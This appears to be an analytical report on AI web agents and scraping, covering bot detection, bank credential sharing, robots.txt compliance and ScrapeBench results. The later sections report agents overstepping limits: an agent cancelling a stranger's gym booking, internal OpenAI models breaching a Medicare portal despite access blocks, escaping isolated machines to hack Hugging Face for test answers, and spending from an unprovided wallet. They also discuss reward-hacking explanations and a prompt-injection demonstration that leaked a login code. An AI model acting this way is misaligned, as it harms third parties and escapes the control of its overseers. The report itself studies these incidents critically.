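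Classification by browser traits alone gave an F1 score of 0.82. Three of the agents produced identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same computer, so no classifier could have told them apart by fingerprint. Classification by typing, scrolling and pointer movement gave a score above 0.99. People typed more slowly than any of the agents, and their timing varied much more.

Behaviour was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding browser traits brought it back to at least 0.93. With both kinds of evidence, accuracy levelled off about a minute into a visit, by which time an agent may have read several pages. Reading a catalogue involves little typing, so a scraper probably gives a site less behaviour to analyse than the agents in these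 tests did.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies the language model behind an agent from its actions on the page, even when all the agents use the same browser software. Changing the browser's traits would not hide this evidence.

All these classifiers learn to recognise particular products or models, which limits their use in practice. *FP-Agent* states that its classifier is not designed to identify an agent it has never seen. The upkeep that used to wear down scrapers now burdens defenders too, because they have to collect new examples whenever a new agent appears or an old one changes. Fayolle and colleagues noticed several tools changing during their four-month study.

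Few websites have access to anything like these classifiers. *FP-Agent* also tested Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents: Manus, which identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots. The controls stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but not the agents working in users' browsers.

Paid products may do better, though there is little independent evidence. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* found significant differences between five systems that check visitors in the background, one of which Roundtable sells.

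### What a local agent brings with it

A professional scraper who wants to look like an ordinary customer has to rent household IP addresses, run real browsers on many machines, and keep their traits consistent. A novice who installs an agent in their own browser already has most of this. Their home IP address usually has no record of abuse, and the agent runs in the browser they use every day, with its real fonts, screen and hardware. An extension such as Claude for Chrome can also use the browser's stored cookies, so a shop may recognise the visitor as a returning customer.

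HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, also reports this difference: some agents run from stable infrastructure, while others take on the characteristics of a consumer's device. It concludes that an IP address and browser name rarely give complete information about a visitor.

Cloud agents are easier to spot because a company runs them on many similar machines. In Fayolle and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's agent always connected through Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union and signed its requests to identify itself. BrowserUse and the commercial agent Skyvern were better disguised, as each routed its ordinary cloud visits through American household connections on more than 30 networks. This routing comes with the service, so users don't need to know what a household connection is or why it helps.

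A website can still detect a cloud agent by the way its machines change together. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telephone company began receiving a new stream of automated visits. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts, while identifying themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

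Then the browser's maker released an update. The telephone company's customers took about two weeks to install it, but the share of the new traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, which suggested that one operator was updating all the machines. This method would not work on local agents, because each user decides when to update their own browser.

The telephone company recognised the agent and let it continue. Its detection system scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and staff only monitored them. A shop could block PhantomJS and lose almost no customers, since hardly any used it, but blocking a popular personal agent turns away people who may want to buy something. As a web agent spreads, it can therefore become easier to recognise, as PhantomJS did, but harder for a business to block.

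Scrapers benefit from this tolerance. In another sample, Cequence found that 85% of 281,627 agent visits in October involved reading pages or comparing products, which it regards as mostly harmless. The company advises websites to save extra checks for payments and account changes. A site that follows this advice would probably let a hobbyist's agent copy 500 prices, because the agent only reads pages.

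Letting in every visitor that uses a familiar agent's name is risky, however. Over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them came from attackers trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and all ended in errors. This fake traffic was about one and a half times all the genuine agent traffic that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

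Traffic statistics are a poor measure of how many local agents are in use. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can measure only bots that identify themselves or match a known signature. A local agent that does neither looks like a person using a browser, so the small published shares of agent traffic are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

### From one page to a whole catalogue

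The honeysite study shows that some agents can get past a site's initial access checks, but several features of the test made this easier than it would be on a large commercial site.

Fayolle and colleagues tested the free versions of Cloudflare's products. They write that the paid versions add more controls but use the same detection technology, so paying might change the result less than expected. They tested none of the specialised commercial services, which is a bigger limitation. Sarı's commercial scrapers had the least trouble on sites that used Cloudflare and the most on sites that used Imperva, which suggests that the honeysites had some of the weaker protection on the market.

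Scraping from university addresses also helped. Cloudflare's free bot blocking let through even the undisguised command-line tools, and the researchers found from their logs that it was blocking only traffic from known data centres. A home address would probably have worked as well, but a novice using a cloud agent can't rely on the same result.

The results are also somewhat noisy. One version of BrowserUse passed each part of the Cloudflare combination separately but failed the full combination. Crawl4AI's ordinary mode failed Cloudflare's free bot blocking, while plain scripts passed it. Any single entry in the table is therefore weak evidence. The broad difference between agents and older tools is better supported, because it holds for both combinations and several agents.

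Most importantly, the visits were few and slow. Each honeysite received about five visits a day on average, and each visit involved a single page and a short form, so an anti-bot service that counts requests had too few to act on. *Web Runner 2049* tested 1,000 pages per site and found that a tool that opened the first page without trouble could still be blocked hundreds of pages later. No published study seems to have repeated that test with web agents on commercially protected sites, so it is unknown how many pages they could collect before being blocked.

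The effect of a limit on each address depends on how many pages a scraper wants. Suppose a shop allows each address 1,000 pages a day before it blocks or challenges the visitor. A hobbyist who uses a local agent to collect 500 pages from home never reaches the limit. A firm that wants 5 million pages would need 5,000 days at one address, or nearly 14 years. To finish in a month, it would need about 167 addresses and would have to keep them from looking like one operation. A local agent gives its user only one good address and one real browser, so it helps the firm very little.

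But the limit would not stop the 10,000 hobbyists in the earlier example, who together take as many pages as the firm. If they all used the same local agent, their visits might have only the agent's traits in common. The shop could use those traits to set one shared limit for everyone who uses that agent, but this would also limit customers who use it to buy something.

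## Logins and delegated accounts

A login requires access to an account but no programming skill. An account holder gets past it by typing a password, and so does any software the holder gives access to. After that, the operator relies on limits on what each account may see and request, and on the terms of service the holder accepted.

Twitter adopted this kind of protection in mid-2023. At the end of June, it stopped letting people read posts without an account. Its owner, Elon Musk, then announced daily reading limits, which he blamed on heavy scraping. Paying accounts could read 6,000 posts a day, established free accounts 600 and new free accounts 300. Musk raised the limits within hours, after ordinary users had run into them. Even under the original limits, a hobbyist with an established free account could have collected 500 posts on the first day, while a firm using one such account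 would have needed almost 23 years to collect 5 million.

### Financial apps that signed in as their customers

Personal-finance apps are the closest precedent for web agents that use people's accounts. Budgeting services such as Mint, which launched in 2007, showed a customer's accounts at several banks on one screen. Most banks offered no way for outside software to request this information, so customers gave the apps their bank passwords.

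The customer picked a bank in the app and entered their username and password for its website. The app passed these to an aggregator, a company such as Yodlee or Plaid that maintained connections to thousands of banks. The aggregator's software signed in to the bank's website as the customer. If the bank asked a security question or sent a code, the app showed the request to the customer and passed on the answer. The software then copied the balances and transactions from the pages. The aggregator kept the password so it could sign in again, often every day, whether or not the customer had opened the app. These visits continued until the customer changed the password or the bank blocked them.

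The customer needed no technical skill, because the aggregator maintained the scrapers for everyone. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimated that at least 100 million Americans had authorised a company to access their financial data. It put access attempts in 2022 at 50 billion to 100 billion, or up to about 1,000 per person. Those figures include access through interfaces that banks provided, so they overstate password sharing.

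Banks' first objection was about security. A budgeting app only needed to read transactions, but a thief who got its copy of a customer's password might be able to move money. Aggregators held millions of these passwords.

Banks also worried about liability. In an April 2016 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that if a rogue employee at an aggregator used a customer's password to steal money, the customer would bear the loss. He also complained that aggregators took more data than they needed and kept collecting it for years after customers stopped using the service.

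A third complaint was the load on banks' systems, and the spread of authorised connections has not resolved it. CNBC reported in July 2025 that, according to an internal JPMorgan memo, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in one month, of which customers had started only 13%.

Banks also had a commercial motive, since many of the apps competed with them. But blocking the apps annoyed the customers who had chosen to use them. When several large US banks restricted aggregators in late 2015, budgeting apps stopped updating for some of those banks' customers.

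### From passwords to authorised interfaces

The alternative was an authorised interface, a connection that a bank provides for outside software. The customer signs in directly with the bank and approves a limited permission, such as reading transactions. The app never receives the password, and the bank can distinguish the app's visits from the customer's.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, required banks to let companies read a customer's accounts whenever the customer agreed. Banks could not require a contract first. In return, the companies had to register with a national regulator and carry insurance. Since September 2019, they have also had to identify themselves with a digital certificate instead of posing as the customer.

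PSD2 still allowed some scraping. A bank could build a separate interface or let registered companies use its ordinary website. If it built the interface, it generally had to keep the website available to them as a backup unless its regulator granted an exemption. Under the directive, if someone makes a payment without the customer's permission, the bank normally refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company at fault. In a 2023 review, the European Commission judged the results mixed, partly because the quality of banks' interfaces varied.

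In the United States, banks and aggregators have mostly negotiated their own terms. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that many banks have signed data-sharing agreements, in part to end insecure data collection, while others are waiting until the law is settled. PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms* reports that JPMorgan's agreements include fees for access to customer data.

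A federal rule would have banned such fees. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The CFPB began work in 2016 on the rule to implement that section, as American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* recounts, and finished in October 2024. Banks sued, and the bureau's new leadership declined to defend the rule. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky delayed the rule's compliance dates until the bureau finishes reconsidering it, according to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025).

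PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite* explains that Judge Danny Reeves halted the rule partly because he read the statute as giving access to the consumer or to an agent with duties like a trustee's, and not to commercial third parties. If other courts agree, an AI company will find it hard to claim a legal right to enter its users' bank accounts.

The bureau sent a new proposal to the White House for review in the summer of 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, but the bureau does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. In *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expected the proposal to let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. In the cost model,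 these fees would add to the running cost r, and an agent that checks an account many times a day would cost more than one that checks it weekly.

Some financial services still rely on customers sharing their bank passwords. JPMorgan's finance chief said on the bank's October 2026 earnings call that it was blocking some of these services, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Aggregators have signed in with customers' passwords since around 1999, and US banks have not ended the practice in more than 25 years.

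### Agents in a signed-in session

Perplexity's Comet is a local agent. It works in a browser where the user may already be signed in to a shop, an email account and a bank, in which case it doesn't need the passwords.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can browse, send email and make purchases through any accounts their user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can also act without waiting for a new request, much like the budgeting apps that kept accessing a customer's bank account while the customer was doing something else.

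Banks have responded to agents much as they did to aggregators. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login. Most banks' rules require customers to sign in themselves. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or confirm that a customer had authorised them. Some agents also seemed to go beyond their users' instructions.

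That last claim rests on anonymous sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The restrictions are better documented. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said within one week that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. That is very few for a company with tens of millions of accounts, so either few customers have tried to use the agent there or Schwab fails to detect most of those who do.

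JPMorgan's executives said customers could be responsible if an agent using their login did something they didn't want, much as Dimon had warned about aggregators ten years earlier. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is working with agent developers on rules for who pays, and wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

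Banks have a stronger commercial motive to keep agents out this time. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could automatically move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the US, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, so they would have reason to block such agents even if the agents were perfectly secure.

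Citi has adopted a familiar compromise, barring agents from signing in but letting customers share read-only data through approved providers. Mills reports that most banks either allow such access or are moving towards it. Read-only access is enough for someone who wants a spreadsheet of their own transactions.

Unlike budgeting apps, agents can visit almost any site that their user can. Aggregators began without contracts too, but a few aggregators and a few large banks accounted for much of the traffic, so they could negotiate. An agent's maker can't negotiate with every shop, forum, employer and doctor's office where its users have accounts, and most of these have no authorised interface to offer instead. Some operators have objected anyway. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, and Facebook had earlier sued Power Ventures for entering users' accounts with their passwords.

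Standard security advice is also less useful. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Comet's users can follow that advice and still give the agent access to their accounts.

A more serious difference is that an agent's language model may treat text on a page as an instruction from its user, a problem known as prompt injection. An aggregator's scraper only copied a payment's description into a database. Strangers write much of the text on a social network or in a mailbox, so someone with no permission from either the user or the site could direct software inside the user's account.

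Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome against prompt injection before releasing it to a small group in August 2025. Without protections, 23.6% of the test attacks succeeded, and with them 11.2% did. By November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model. That is still a lot for software that reads hundreds of strangers' messages, especially if attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

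### What second factors still stop

A second factor is proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. It works well against strangers. Google reported in 2019 that, among the attacks it studied, texting a code to the user's phone stopped 100% of automated attempts to break into accounts, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Asking for approval on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk phishing attacks and 90% of targeted attacks.

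If a site emails a login code, an agent that acts for the account holder and can read the mailbox has both factors. That is why the emailed code made so little difference in Bhardwaj and colleagues' benchmark. A local agent may not face the check at all, because its user has already passed it and the session is still open.

Access to the mailbox also makes prompt injection more dangerous. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave, which competes with Perplexity, demonstrated this on Comet with a test account. The user asked for a summary of a discussion page that contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them, fetched a login code that served as a second factor from the user's email, and posted it where the attacker could read it. Perplexity changed Comet in response, though Brave said the first fix was incomplete.

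A second factor protects more when the agent can't reach it. PSD2 requires that approval of an online payment be tied to its amount and recipient. If the customer gives that approval with a fingerprint on their phone, an agent in their laptop's browser can prepare the payment but can't complete it. Bank of America similarly wants a person to approve outgoing money.

Requiring a second factor for each action works for payments because people make few of them. Nobody would approve 500 page views one at a time, so a second factor does little to stop an account holder from scraping.

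### What one account can see

Once logged in, a scraper is still limited to what the account holder may see. A novice with an agent can copy ten years of their own bank transactions but no other customer's, however well the agent works.

On some other sites, one account can see much more. An account on a professional network can open many strangers' profiles, and a Facebook account can see whatever friends have shared. Around 2014, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook and gave it access to their accounts through the company's authorised interface. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed it, and that the data had gone to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app needed no stolen passwords or fake accounts, because Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends.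 Facebook removed that permission for all apps in 2015.

Novices could scrape from their own accounts before web agents existed, though agents make it more convenient. In July 2022, Meta sued Octopus Data, which sold subscriptions to the point-and-click tool Octoparse. Meta alleged that customers gave the company their Facebook and Instagram logins, and that its software collected the data those accounts could access, including friends' phone numbers and dates of birth.

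Collecting more data than one account allows requires many accounts, and one way to get them is to recruit their real holders. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. Facebook closed the researchers' own accounts in August 2021. The makers of popular AI agents have far more signed-in users than that project had volunteers, so they could in principle gather much more data, though no published case seems to show one doing so.

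Companies that scrape social networks have more often relied on fake accounts. In January 2023, Meta sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake Facebook accounts to collect data on more than 600,000 people. That is about 16 people per account, although some accounts may have served other purposes. Meta said it had disabled the accounts.

LinkedIn has described even larger operations. In January 2025 it sued Proxycurl, a company that sold profile data, alleging that it had created hundreds of thousands of fake accounts. Proxycurl shut down that July. In October LinkedIn sued another seller, ProAPIs, over more than a million alleged fake accounts, and said the company charged customers up to $15,000 a month. These figures come from LinkedIn, and platforms have an interest in making scraping operations look large. But a seller would have little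 reason to keep creating accounts if it could get the same data from a few dozen.

The cost depends heavily on how long each account lasts. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2025 that the phone check needed to open a fake account cost about 26 cents on average in the United States and nearly $5 in Japan. The table uses the American price for the firm in the earlier example, which wants 5 million pages.

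| Pages each account collects before the site closes it | Accounts needed | Cost of phone checks |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (600 a day for 30 days) | 278 | $72 |
| 600 (one day at Twitter's original limit) | 8,334 | $2,167 |
| 16 (about the ratio in Meta's case against Voyager) | 312,500 | $81,250 |

A daily limit alone adds almost nothing to the firm's costs. Closing accounts quickly adds far more, but even $81,250 would not stop a firm that expects to earn $1 million from the data. The firm would also have to pay for network addresses and for people or software to keep the accounts looking genuine. An agent can help with some of that work, but its user still has to obtain every phone number.

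A novice needs only the account they already have, but losing it would hurt more than losing a fake one, which costs 26 cents to replace. A real account may hold ten years of professional contacts. Closing accounts may therefore deter novices who use their own accounts more than it deters a company with thousands of fake ones, provided the novices know that the agent is putting their accounts at risk.

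## Whether agents stop when told to

Many sites have no login, and their operators rely on requests in robots.txt or the terms of service to keep automated visitors away. These requests cannot block access, so their effect depends on who runs the visiting software and whether that software follows them.

### A convention among crawler operators

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, a year after an MIT student built the first known web crawler. There were so few crawlers then that their operators could discuss problems on one mailing list. Search engines later had a commercial reason to cooperate, since they needed access to sites' pages and sent visitors in return. The convention worked without enforcement as long as most crawlers belonged to organisations that expected to crawl the same sites again.

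Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well robots.txt still works. They posted three increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy site at their university, for two weeks each. In the mildest, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. In the next, they asked most bots to keep to a single folder, and in the strictest, they asked them to stay out completely. The table shows how often some of the bots followed each rule.

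| Visitor | Wait 30 seconds | Keep to one folder | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic's training crawler) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for users' questions) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity's search crawler) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple's search crawler) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance's training crawler) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
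| Headless Chrome (automated browser) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Python-requests (library for scripts) | 46% | 5% | 1% |

Averaged over all types of bot, compliance fell from 62% with the mildest rule, a 30-second wait between pages, to 26% with the strictest. Many bots wait that long anyway, so the high figures for the mildest rule partly reflect what bots already did.

A novice's script belongs in the last row. Beginners often fetch pages with Python-requests, which does not check robots.txt unless the programmer adds that step, so they can ignore the file without knowing it exists. Scrapy's makers made the opposite choice for their users, and it obeys the file by default.

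ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban perfectly but mostly ignored the rule about folders. It may have been working from an old copy of the file, since fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked for changes within a week on other sites in the study. Impostors using these bots' names may also account for some of the disobedience. Visits under 18 bot names occasionally came from unexpected networks, though for Googlebot this was only 33 of 9,103 visits. The study also covers only bots that give a name, and those that hide their identity have less reason to obey.

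### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading sites' restrictions on its bots (summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). Some sites had banned Perplexity's named bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity then sent an unnamed crawler that looked like an ordinary browser and used other network addresses. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million requests a day from this crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the named bots.

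Cloudflare also described a test on new websites that no search engine had listed and whose robots.txt files banned all bots. Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents, while ChatGPT's fetcher read the file and stopped.

Perplexity rejected the accusation, according to the site thevergetoday. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally, for Perplexity's. It also argued that "user-driven agents" differ from crawlers because they fetch only what a user has asked for.

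If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's daily count is wrong, but that error would not explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, since it sells bot protection and had started letting sites charge AI crawlers a month earlier. Signed agent identity, which lets a site verify who sent a request, would make such disputes easier to settle.

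The argument about user-driven agents is stronger. Koster designed robots.txt for programs that roam the web by themselves, and a browser does not check it when a person clicks a link. But OpenAI's fetcher obeyed the full ban in Kim and colleagues' study, so a company can choose to apply the file to users' requests. The argument also doesn't justify returning in disguise after a firewall has blocked the visit, because a firewall rule, unlike robots.txt, is more than a request.

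Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. This could put pressure on Perplexity because it is a single company with a reputation to protect. A site cannot put the same pressure on thousands of people who each send an agent once.

### What agents do with posted rules

ScrapeBench is the largest test of whether such agents follow a site's rules. Imperial and colleagues gave six models a tool for fetching web pages and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that forbid scraping and 269 that do not. Fetching anything from a forbidden site other than robots.txt or legal pages counted as a violation, and declining to scrape a permitted site counted as over-refusal.

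The researchers worded the request in eight ways. The plain version gave only the task. Others mentioned that sites have rules, told the agent to comply, linked to the rules, or included their text with or without an instruction to comply. The strictest version added a legal warning, and an adversarial version told the agent to ignore the rules. The table shows compliance on the forbidden sites for four of these versions and the results from the experiment on people.

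| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
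| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Novices are most likely to ask an agent to scrape a site without mentioning the site's rules, and five of the six models almost never complied with those rules when asked this way. A general reminder that sites have rules made little difference. An explicit instruction to comply raised Claude's compliance rate to 40.1% and Gemini's to 26.8%.

Pasting in the rules had the largest effect. Even without a legal warning, it brought Claude to 83.6%, Gemini to 75.2% and GPT-5.2 to 73.9%, but Qwen stayed at 2.9%. Adding the warning and an instruction to comply barely changed Claude's rate and lowered GPT-5.2's.

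Agents often opened the rules without following them. When GPT-5.2 received links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of the sites. The researchers examined 1,260 violations and found a stated reason in 535. In 69.7% of those, the agent took robots.txt as permission and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5% it misread the terms as allowing scraping, and in 0.9% it dismissed them as not legally binding.

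Most of the forbidden sites ban scraping only in their terms, so an agent can easily mistake robots.txt for permission. Imperial and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misinterpret the rules and seldom reject them outright. The reasons agents gave support this, but they gave none for more than half of the violations.

The test's design probably explains some of the gap between linked and pasted rules. The fetching tool cut every page off after 8,000 characters, but pasted terms could run to 100,000. An agent that opened a long page of terms may never have received the sentence forbidding scraping.

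Some links also led to the wrong page. In the paper's four example runs by Claude, none of the links led directly to the site's general terms of use. The link for Microsoft led to a page about recycling. Claude reported that it could not check the real terms, but fetched the landing page anyway. That is a violation, though less blatant than reading a ban and ignoring it.

If the main problem is that agents don't have the full rules, AI companies could supply them. Novices are unlikely to paste in a site's terms themselves, and Imperial and colleagues suggest that companies might build similar prompts into their products. Terms of 100,000 characters are roughly 25,000 tokens, which would cost about 13 cents to read once at the price the researchers paid for Claude. A hobbyist who wants 500 pages from one site would need to pay that only once, but reading terms of that length for 500 sites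 would cost about $65, even if the user wanted only one page from each.

### How people compare

The paper's abstract describes people's compliance as "comparable" to agents'. This does not fit the results for the plain request, where people declined about half of the forbidden sites and most agents declined almost none. It fits the results for the legal warning better, where people's compliance rate of 65.1% falls within the agents' range.

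Agents were much better than people at telling forbidden sites from permitted ones, provided they had the full rules. With the rules pasted in, Claude declined 83.6% of forbidden sites and 8.2% of permitted ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. Gemini's gap was 74 points. For people, the gap was 10 points with the plain request and 19 with the warning.

One reason is that people often didn't read the rules. When participants had links to the terms, they opened them for only 38.9% of the forbidden sites. The warning raised this to 57.8%. People who opened the terms complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't, but more cautious people may be more likely both to read terms and to comply.

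The effect of the warning on people is less certain than the paper suggests. Its statistical tests treat the 450 decisions in each group as independent, but each participant made 15 of them and tended to answer consistently. The paper's estimate of that consistency implies that the 450 decisions carry about as much information as 79 independent ones, which makes the rise from 48.9% to 65.1% only borderline statistically significant.

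ScrapeBench also leaves out much of what matters to website operators. It counts fetching one page as a violation, the same as copying a whole catalogue. The agents identified themselves as an academic research bot and could finish the task without getting past any barrier. GPT-5.2 came closest to bypassing one when it read 409 sites through outside services that fetch pages on request. In a small share of these cases, the site had first blocked the agent. The researchers scored the use of these services the same way as direct access, so the test doesn't measure how agents respond to enforcement.

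### Barriers that nobody asked the agent to cross

Before agents, someone had to want to get past a site's controls. Spitler wrote a program to collect AT&T's data, and Explorica paid for one to copy a competitor's prices. A point-and-click tool collected only what its user had marked. But an agent can choose a method its user never considered, so the history of novices offers little guidance about accidental circumvention.

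An Australian named Andrew asked an agent to book a popular gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw that let it reserve places months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked for a better position on a waiting list. The agent discovered that any customer could cancel someone else's reservation, and it took a stranger off the list. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

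According to NDTV, Andrew works for a company that sells AI products and was testing OpenClaw with Claude, so he was not a typical novice. But neither of his requests required any skill. The courts would have to decide whether a user in his position is liable for what an agent does.

Willison (2026) identifies the model as Opus 4.6, which refused nearly every ScrapeBench request to ignore a site's rules. Andrew had made an ordinary request and didn't mention rules. The contrast suggests that the model reacted more strongly to a user's stated bad intentions than to a harmful method it had found itself.

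The gym had relied on nobody looking closely at its booking system, as AT&T had with its login page. People with the skill to find such flaws rarely have a reason to examine a gym's website, but an agent may do so while running an errand. This exposes small businesses that experts would not have bothered to examine.

More serious cases came from OpenAI's internal models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one from documents released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, an agent without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated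 access blocks.

OpenAI told the agency in charge of Medicare that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

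OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not notify the agency until September 10, 83 days after it happened. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar case, in which another internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website that had initially blocked it. A third model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and spent money from it to complete a task. By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

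The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 very difficult cyber security tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the tasks, and obtained some private data. They also communicated through message boards that OpenAI had not authorised.

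Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was less open about another incident earlier in the year, when a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

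These cases show that agents can cross barriers without being asked to, but they are poor evidence of how often a novice's agent would. OpenAI's models had fewer safeguards than its public products, and the ExploitGym tasks called for breaking into software. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. If that review covered all 19 incidents, the rate was at most about one per 100 million runs. The true rate could be much higher, because OpenAI found most of the incidents months late and may have missed others.

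### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI first explained the Hugging Face intrusion by saying that its models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal (Fortune, 2026). Its August report adds that agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion, which is good evidence that being stuck contributed to the behaviour.

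A rival explanation is that training had taught the models to cheat. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program rewards any cheating it fails to detect, which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI's report partly supports this explanation, finding that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools increased during one training run and that training then reinforced them. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect.

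Persistence and rewarded cheating probably both played a part, but they pose different risks for someone who wants an agent to collect 500 prices from a catalogue. If agents break rules only when they are stuck, the risk is small when the catalogue is easy to scrape, and a harder catalogue calls for an agent that can report failure and stop. An agent that has learned to cheat may take a forbidden shortcut even when an honest method would work.

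The agents' reasoning about rewards could also be wrong. Many already had the answer they needed but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's grader performed no such check, and OpenAI notes that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

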